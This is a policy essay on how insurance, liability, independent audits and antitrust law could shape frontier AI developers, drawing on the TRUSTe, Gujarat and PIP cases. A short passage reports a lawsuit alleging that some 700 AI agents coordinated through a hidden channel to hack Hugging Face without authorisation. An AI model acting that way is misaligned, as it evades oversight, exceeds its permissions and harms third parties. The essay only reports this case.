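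### Cover for frontier developers

In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide frontier models. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

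Anthropic's share prospectus warns that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Prospectuses list almost everything that could go wrong. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), Ortutay counted 93 pages on risks in this 335-page prospectus. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a disaster is likely, but better evidence about Anthropic's insurance, which the company knows well.

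Insurers have little leverage over developers because so little cover is available. The hypothetical developer in the earlier deterrence calculation gained about $615 million by releasing a faulty model eight weeks early. No sensible company would pay more for a policy than its maximum payout, so a $300 million policy could cost the developer at most $300 million. Even that premium would not make it wait, because it is less than half the gain from releasing early.

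Developers can also insure themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can be a sensible way to put money aside, but it is unlikely to refuse cover because its owner failed a test.

Contracts further reduce developers' need for insurance. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spends $200,000 a year on a model could therefore recover no more than $200,000, even if a failure cost it $20 million. Developers promise to cover copyright claims against customers, but CSIS finds that this protection does not cover injury, discrimination or cyberattacks. The cap applies only to customers, so anyone else harmed by a model could claim the full loss if the law allowed the claim.

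### What the OpenAI lawsuits leave open

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the first real test of such a claim. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI over it in San Francisco on 29 September. The complaint describes about 1,200 agents communicating through a hidden channel, about 700 of which joined the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

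A California law that took effect in January 2026 helps LASST. Under it, a company that developed or used an AI system can no longer defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Zaharoff, 2026). OpenAI can still dispute causation or whether it could have foreseen the attack. The state's anti-hacking law, on which LASST relies, covers people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission, so the court may have to decide whether a company knowingly does what its agents did against its wishes.

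LASST must also show that it has the right to sue, since the agents attacked Hugging Face, which is not a party to the case. LASST argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes LASST's more plausible.

California's attorney general filed the state's own case on 16 November. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That reply would worry an insurer, because if OpenAI is right, all of the insurer's AI customers could have the same accident. Neither case had led to a publicly reported ruling by early December.

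Insurers might learn little about what to charge even if OpenAI loses. LASST is not seeking damages. The state is seeking civil penalties, but California's insurance code forbids insurers to pay fines or penalties in unfair-competition cases that the state brings. A damages claim by Hugging Face would be more useful, because it would put a dollar figure on the harm from an attack by an AI agent. Hugging Face has instead asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed at the time of the CSIS report.

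Anthropic has told investors about the same uncertainty, warning that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents but that the legal framework is unclear, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Legislators have done little to clarify it. California's SB 1047 would have made some developers liable for harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, does not focus on liability (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025).

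### The case for insurers as private regulators

Supporters of insurance as a form of regulation want the law to create the missing demand, mainly because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of that disaster by one in a thousand. The safeguard would save the public an expected $1 billion a year but save the developer only $200 million, because bankruptcy would limit its loss. If the safeguard cost $500 million a year, a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

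*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), by Cristian Trout of AIUC, sets out when insurance could correct this. Insurance at first makes the problem worse, because an insured company has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. The insurer can counteract this by leaving part of the loss with the customer, inspecting the customer's work, charging riskier customers more and refusing claims after gross negligence. It can also pay for safety research. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness it encourages.

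Trout expects insurance to help most where a catastrophe would hurt people who are not the developer's customers. If a chatbot gives bad answers, customers complain or leave, so an insurer adds little. Outsiders harmed in a cyberattack can't put pressure on the developer by leaving.

Trout doesn't expect the existing market to deliver this benefit. He proposes a law requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual that they would own together. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut it, so it would not need to cut prices or ask fewer questions to win business, as competing insurers may do. Members of a mutual would also pay for one another's accidents, which would give them a reason to watch one another. Trout would not let a developer satisfy the law with a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company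 it insures.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award extra damages after a small accident if the same conduct could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose each unmonitored test of an AI agent has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The risk of disaster adds an expected $1 million of harm per test. Since there is one small accident per 100 tests on average, each accident would have to carry $100 million in extra damages to make the developer pay for that risk.

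Weil would also require developers to carry insurance in proportion to what their models can do. An insurer facing claims of this size would have a strong reason to demand good test results before selling a policy. But American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards much above nine times the compensation are constitutional, while the example uses ten times. California also forbids insurers to pay punitive damages. Courts and legislators would have to change several of these rules before Weil's plan exposed insurers to large losses.

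### Why insurers may not play that role

Insurers know very little about how often AI will cause losses or how large those losses will be. The cases CSIS lists range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misinformed a passenger to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. An insurer can't calculate a useful average from losses that vary this much, and models change before it can collect many claims.

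A certificate would solve part of this problem. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not judge frontier models because releases were restricted and public benchmarks were saturated. An independent test would give insurers some information about a model. But they also need to know how often models that pass the test go on to cause a $100 million loss, and the test would not measure that.

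The largest losses would also affect many customers at once. Insurers normally rely on only a few of their customers making large claims in any one year, but if thousands of companies use the same model, one flaw could produce thousands of claims together. The AIUC coalition has suggested a layered arrangement, with about $500 million of private cover, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions, and the government behind both. This would greatly increase the money available but still fall far short of covering the $1 trillion disaster in the example above.

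Some victims would have no claim. A person who caught an engineered disease might never learn that a model had helped to design it, let alone which one. Insurers have no financial reason to prevent harm that never becomes a legal claim. Trout's and Weil's proposals both depend on courts being able to connect the harm to a developer.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Officials once had similar hopes for insurance against cyberattacks. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security convened experts to help that market grow, expecting insurers to work out which precautions worked and reward companies that took them. Insurers sold many more policies, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers did little to improve security. Most based prices on a company's revenue and industry, and relied on questionnaires to learn about its defences.

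Their account is a historical argument, but a study of cyber insurance policies partly supports it. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) collected more than 100 full policies filed with American state regulators and examined the questionnaires and pricing formulas. Many insurers used a flat rate, others also considered the customer's revenue or industry, and only the more sophisticated ones adjusted the price for particular security measures. The study didn't measure whether insured customers suffered fewer attacks, and it predates the surge in ransomware claims that led insurers to raise premiums sharply.

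Insurers became stricter after that surge, and many began to require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with making it standard, though regulators and software companies were also promoting it.

There is also some evidence that insurers could now choose their requirements better. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by turning off services they did not need, were more than five times less likely to have an incident. Companies that used multi-factor authentication were only about 1.4 times less likely to have one. These are correlations, and companies that harden their systems are probably careful in other ways, but a similar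 comparison would be a good start for AI.

An insurance questionnaire is useful only if the answers are accurate. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that the company used it only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy, so Travelers avoided the claim. But Travelers' requirement had not made the company any safer, because nobody had checked the answer before the attack.

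CSIS concludes from this history that AI insurance needs independent verifiers. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, sponsored the report, but the point is reasonable, since a verifier might have caught the false answer. However, cyber insurers could have demanded outside evidence all along. ISO had published a certifiable security standard by 2005, and SOC 2 reports date from 2011, yet insurers still relied mainly on questionnaires. An insurer that demands more evidence risks losing customers to one with a shorter form, which is why Trout wants a single insurer. Even the Institute for Law & AI, which sees considerable room for insurers to reduce harm in its reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, accepts that many conditions would have to be met first.

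Competition is especially hard on strict insurers when prices are falling. Cyber premiums worldwide roughly doubled between 2021 and 2022, then grew more slowly, and in 2024 American premiums fell by 7%, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026). Some companies chose to go without cover, which frontier developers could afford more easily than most.

A few states are trying to give certificates legal weight, which could change what insurers ask for. Connecticut will license up to five private verifiers in a pilot from July 2027, and courts will be able to treat a successful verification as evidence in the company's favour. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a verified company is not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked for. An injured person could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct,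 such as lying to the verifier. An insurer could safely offer a verified company a large discount under the Ohio bill, but the company would have much less liability to insure.

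## What keeps a standards body from punishing a developer?

A standards body has reason to go easy on a developer that fails a test, because it often needs the developer's money or cooperation and because a harsh penalty can get it sued. The financial reason is more serious. Antitrust risk comes mainly from joint action, such as an agreement among competitors to shut out a rival or hold back products. The law leaves a body fairly free to test models, publish the results and expel members that break its rules.

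### TRUSTe's missing reviews

TRUSTe, a Californian company, sold websites privacy seals to display to reassure visitors, and told the public that it checked every holder once a year. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its reviews. TRUSTe said the lapses affected fewer than 10% of its reviews, all for clients on multi-year contracts.

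The contracts may explain the lapses. Once a client had paid for several years, a review could only cost TRUSTe money, in staff time or in a lost customer if the website failed. Visitors relied on the seal, but they paid nothing and could not tell whether a review had taken place.

The economist Benjamin Edelman compared TRUSTe's clients with other websites, using safety ratings from a separate company. Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. As with Responsible Care, the programme seems to have attracted poor performers.

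A body can also depend on developers without charging them for tests. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs them to grant access. If a body's members sit on its committees, it may never reach a harsh finding, because they can write a standard that is hard to fail. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* points out that industry participants in standards groups have an incentive to keep specifications loose.

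Certifiers also have commercial reasons not to publish failures. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) gives three reasons why a certifier might not name unsuccessful applicants. The simplest is that sellers want to avoid the stigma. A certifier that published every rejection would probably get fewer applications.

### How a developer picks its tester

A certifier can't be completely lenient, because a seal that buyers know is worthless doesn't help sell a product. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses how a seller chooses a certifier. The certifier studies the product and decides whether to endorse it, and buyers then decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much they favour the seller's interests over quality for users. The seller does best by choosing the most favourable certifier that buyers will still believe.

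Suppose buyers think there is a 60% chance that a developer's new model is safe, and will buy it only if they are at least 75% sure. The developer has to choose an evaluator before it knows the result. All three available evaluators pass every safe model, but they differ in how many unsafe ones they pass.

| Evaluator | Unsafe models it passes | Chance that this model passes | Buyers' confidence after a pass | Chance of a sale |
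|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Moderate | Half | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Lenient | All | 100% | 60% | 0% |

The developer picks the moderate evaluator, whose pass is just enough to convince buyers, and one in four of the models that reach buyers this way is unsafe. The more buyers already trust a developer, the weaker the test it can use. If buyers already thought its model was 80% likely to be safe, the developer could use the lenient evaluator. If they thought it was only 40% likely, the developer would need the strict evaluator, because a moderate pass would raise their confidence to only 57%.

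This assumes that buyers know how strict each evaluator is. If they can't tell, and they treat any pass as if it came from a moderately strict evaluator, the developer will hire the lenient evaluator and always make the sale. The buyers' 75% threshold also reflects only their own risks. A bank may accept a model that has a small chance of helping someone make a weapon, since the bank is unlikely to be the victim.

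Restricting the choice of certifier can help users. In the working-paper version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, a seller with few certifiers to choose from has to make more concessions to users than it would like. But Lerner and Tirole also found that regulation could not improve on private choices for some standards, and that partial regulation could make matters worse for others. Those results are less reassuring for frontier AI, where many of the people at risk are neither buyers nor sellers.

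### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment on 473 plants. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supports evaluations of development programmes, 233 of the plants used a new audit system, while the others kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

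The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

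Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant.

The plants then cut their pollution. The average fall was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it came mostly from the dirtiest plants. This is stronger evidence than most on certification, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system.

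The experiment can't show how well each change would have worked alone, because the researchers introduced the first three together. Random assignment without the repeat visits might have achieved much less. Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close and have its water and electricity cut off, so owners had good reason to worry about an honest report.

### The auditors in the White House accord

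Under the White House accord, each AI developer chooses and pays its own auditor, as did the plants that kept the old system. There is no minimum standard for auditors, so a customer who hears that two developers were both audited can't tell which audit was lenient. TRUSTe had at least promised yearly reviews, but these auditors have no deadline.

Even a completely honest auditor would have less effect than one in Gujarat, because no regulator stands ready to act on its report.

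Two audit firms criticised the accord in November. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, wrote that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, although the evaluator never examined the major risks. The problem is worse if the evaluator also helped to design the controls it is judging. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews.

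Patrick Sullivan, the vice-president of strategy and innovation at A-LIGN, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible audit market protects the public and also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Forum shopping can hurt careful auditors because thorough work takes longer and finds more faults, so their clients may leave for a cheaper and more lenient rival.

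Both firms sell audits, and A-LIGN lists SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 among its services. Stricter rules on who may audit would keep out some of their competitors. Desai also praises a new joint offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a standard Schellman audits against. Their criticism still seems right, because the accord doesn't define an auditor. Their proposed remedies deserve more suspicion, since nothing in Desai's list of rules or the summary of Sullivan's argument would stop a developer from choosing and paying the firm that judges it.

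### Would the usual remedies work?

The simplest change would be for developers to pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, which would then pay the evaluators. An evaluator would then lose no fee by failing a particular model. But a developer that disliked its results could leave and stop paying. If the three founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI paid equal shares, one departure would cost the body a third of its income. The founders could reduce this risk by paying several years' fees in advance, with no refund for leaving.

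Random assignment would stop a developer from picking its tester, but by itself it wouldn't make the tests stricter. In the example above, choosing at random among the three evaluators would let through half of the unsafe models on average, as many as the developer's own choice would. The benefit would come later, when evaluators realised that leniency no longer won them clients. Random assignment would also be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, because few organisations can test a frontier model, and some may lack the security clearance or laboratory skills for a particular test.

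Financial companies have resisted this remedy before. Banks choose and pay the agencies that rate the complex securities they create, and those agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 crisis. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it.

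Repeat testing may be the part of the Gujarat system most useful for AI. A second evaluator could rerun a random tenth of the tests on the same version of the model, and the body could stop using evaluators whose results didn't match the reruns. The developer would have to preserve that version with its safeguards and test logs. Germer (2026) makes a similar point about the FRONTIER Act in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill would also leave developers to hire their own evaluators, though from a licensed list.

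Accreditation could exclude incompetent firms and those that consult for the companies they audit. But if the Authority certifies auditors as planned, the developers who run it would choose who may audit them, so the conflict of interest would shift from the auditors to the accreditor. An accreditor also needs an agreed audit method to check firms against. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that Illinois' new AI law requires an audit from a profession that doesn't exist yet.

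A board with a majority of outsiders would make it harder for developers to block a penalty. It would help much less if the founders appointed the outsiders for short terms, or if developers' employees still wrote the tests. For a body as small as the planned Authority, paying in advance and repeating tests at random look like better first steps, since neither requires many evaluators or a new law.

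### When a penalty becomes a boycott

American antitrust law mainly targets agreements between competitors. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning that the companies can't defend them by showing they had good reasons for them. A business harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times its losses.

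Four Supreme Court cases show where a standards body can get into trouble.

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association refused its seal of approval to a gas burner, and gas utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The manufacturer alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests. The US Supreme Court held that the complaint described an illegal group boycott, so the case could go ahead. Refusing the seal was a much smaller legal problem than the utilities' joint refusal to supply gas.

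In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a volunteer on one of the society's committees worked for Hydrolevel's main competitor. He helped arrange an official reply to a letter about boiler safety that made Hydrolevel's device look unsafe, and the competitor's salesmen used the reply against Hydrolevel. The Court held that a standards body is liable when people acting with its apparent authority break antitrust law, even if the body did not approve of their actions or benefit from them. An AI standards body could face the same claim if a Google employee on its testing panel failed an OpenAI model for commercial reasons.

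In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a cooperative of office-supply shops expelled a member without a hearing. The US Supreme Court held that such an expulsion is not automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that businesses need to compete. An AI body whose membership is worth little could therefore expel a developer with little legal risk. If its certificate became necessary for sales, each expulsion would carry more risk. FINRA faces less of this risk because a federal statute backs its disciplinary role.

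*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which many American cities adopt as law. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electric wires, recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote against plastic conduit. The law generally protects companies that lobby a government, even for selfish reasons, but the Supreme Court held that this protection did not cover packing a private association's vote. Developers couldn't defend a rigged AI standard by pointing out that Congress might later adopt it.

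### An agreement to delay a model

A standards body's most useful rule would require members to hold back any model that fails its tests, but this rule is also the most likely to cause antitrust problems. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a promise among competitors not to release products looks like an agreement to limit output, which courts ordinarily treat as illegal per se.

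Felstead compares three versions of a scheme in which a failed test triggers a pause. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal pact among the developers. But one company's failure can still delay another's product, because other developers are meant to pause work on similar models. A formal pact carries the most risk. The features that would make it work, such as firm commitments and penalties for breaking them, are also the clearest evidence that an agreement exists.

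Safety may not be a sufficient defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about AI, because a disaster could hurt people who had no part in any sale, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question.

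The White House's encouragement wouldn't protect the companies either. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court said that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a scheme gave it no immunity. Private businesses and state attorneys general could also sue, whatever the federal agencies thought.

The risk depends a great deal on what the body asks its members to do.

| What happens after a failed test | Antitrust risk | Reason |
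|---|---|---|
| The body publishes the result | Low | Customers remain free to buy the model |
| One cloud platform decides alone to stop listing the model | Low | There is no agreement with a competitor |
| The body expels the developer for breaking a rule | Low at first | The risk grows if companies need membership to compete |
| Each developer's contract with the body makes it hold back its own model | Moderate | A judge may see the contracts as one agreement among competitors |
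| Developers agree directly to delay their models | High | The agreement limits output |
| Cloud platforms agree together to drop the developer | High | This closely resembles the gas utilities' boycott |

A federal appeals court confirmed in 1988 that a standards body runs a fairly low legal risk if it only gives an opinion on a product. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute*, a manufacturer sued the institute for being slow to certify its oil-well part. The court ruled for the institute because buyers could still choose uncertified parts.

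A careful body would therefore use written criteria tied to a specific danger and apply them equally to members and outsiders. It would bar competitors' employees from individual cases, keep launch dates and prices from other members, and let each customer decide how to respond. A hold should last only until the developer has fixed the fault. A pause for every member is much harder to justify than a hold on the model that failed.

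The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 could also help. It covers bodies that write voluntary standards and use them to assess products. If such a body notifies the federal agencies, courts have to apply the rule of reason to that work, and claimants can recover only their actual losses, not three times as much. To qualify, the body must have an open process, a balance of interests, fair procedures and a right of appeal. A body controlled by three developers might not be balanced enough, and the law doesn't protect the member companies.

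### Has Congress exempted AI safety work?

As of early December 2026, there were no public reports that Congress had enacted an antitrust exemption for AI safety cooperation, but members had proposed one in detail. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 23 July, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House the same day. Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress was still negotiating.

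The Schiff-Banks bill would protect companies that share information about serious AI risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit a model's development or release, if the companies first gave the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the planned restriction. In court, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce that risk. The Attorney General could still seek to stop a delay that was likely to increase AI risks overall.

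This would give a standards body a much stronger legal basis for a release hold, but the body might need to send a new notice each time a model failed. The notices would be secret, so the public might not learn that developers had agreed to delay anything. The bill is less clear about punishing a developer that refuses to cooperate. It expressly excludes boycotts from its protection for information-sharing. Its protection for delays covers limits on AI models but doesn't mention refusals to sell a developer chips or computing power.

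Supporters argue that companies need the bill because the existing options are too slow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and that an official opinion on a particular plan often takes months. It quotes testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter one type of attack on their models. Both writers work with an institute that advised the bill's sponsors. But Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the existing legal routes leave more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

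In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. Another thought a standards organisation could work under current law. The Chamber doesn't say how many people answered, so this is more a sample of expert arguments than a poll.

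The Trump administration has been hostile to a broad antitrust exemption. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for one so that they could slow development together (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the White House task force and attended the meeting that set the accord's deadlines, as Stan reports, but the companies can hardly assume that his attendance means the FTC approves of joint delays.

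His suspicion is reasonable, because a delay agreed by the leading developers could also protect their lead. But that risk is a better argument for narrow conditions and public notices than for leaving every release hold in doubt. Congress could avoid most of the problem by making the hold a legal requirement, since a developer that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors.

### Developers who sue over a bad result

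A developer can also challenge the way a body reached its decision. The lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* an antitrust violation, but other laws may require one. California's courts expect private associations that control important economic interests to follow a fair procedure. If the body is a non-profit trade group incorporated in California, state law treats an expulsion procedure as fair when the member gets 15 days' notice and a chance to respond at least five days before the expulsion takes effect. That delay is short compared with the months a certifier can take to withdraw a certificate.

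Defamation is a more obvious worry for an evaluator that publishes its findings. A developer would have to show that a damaging factual statement was false. It would probably count as a public figure, and so would also have to prove that the evaluator knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. An evaluator that keeps its logs, reports its uncertainty and lets the developer check the facts before publication should usually win.

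Winning a lawsuit over a critical review can take many years, though. In 1970 the magazine *Consumer Reports* wrote that the sound of instruments from a Bose loudspeaker seemed to wander about the room. Bose sued the magazine's publisher, which won at the Supreme Court in 1984. California now lets defendants ask for early dismissal of weak claims over public statements and recover their legal costs if they succeed. A small evaluator might still soften a report to avoid a fight with a company that has thousands of times its budget.

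### When a certified product causes harm

A certifier can also be sued for being too lenient, which ought to balance the pressure from paying clients. The litigation against TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, shows how slowly this can work. TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

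TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP had hidden the industrial silicone before they took place. The women's lawyers argued that checking the purchasing records would have exposed the fraud, because PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine business records. They did have to investigate if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left compensation largely to national law.

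Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim later that year. In France, a court found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed this in 2015, and a Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in 2021, eleven years after the fraud was discovered. TÜV had official approval to certify medical devices throughout, so accrediting a certifier does not guarantee that it will catch a dishonest client.

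An AI developer could deceive an evaluator more easily than PIP deceived TÜV, by submitting a restricted version of a model and releasing a different one. An evaluator can protect itself by recording exactly which version it tested and insisting on the right to test the public version without warning.

American courts have also allowed some claims against certifiers. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because she had relied on the magazine's seal when she bought them. Such a claim requires that the buyer saw and trusted the endorsement. An auditor under the White House accord reports privately to the developer's board, so a stranger hurt by the model would struggle to show that they had relied on the report. An auditor who was lenient to keep a client would therefore face little legal risk.
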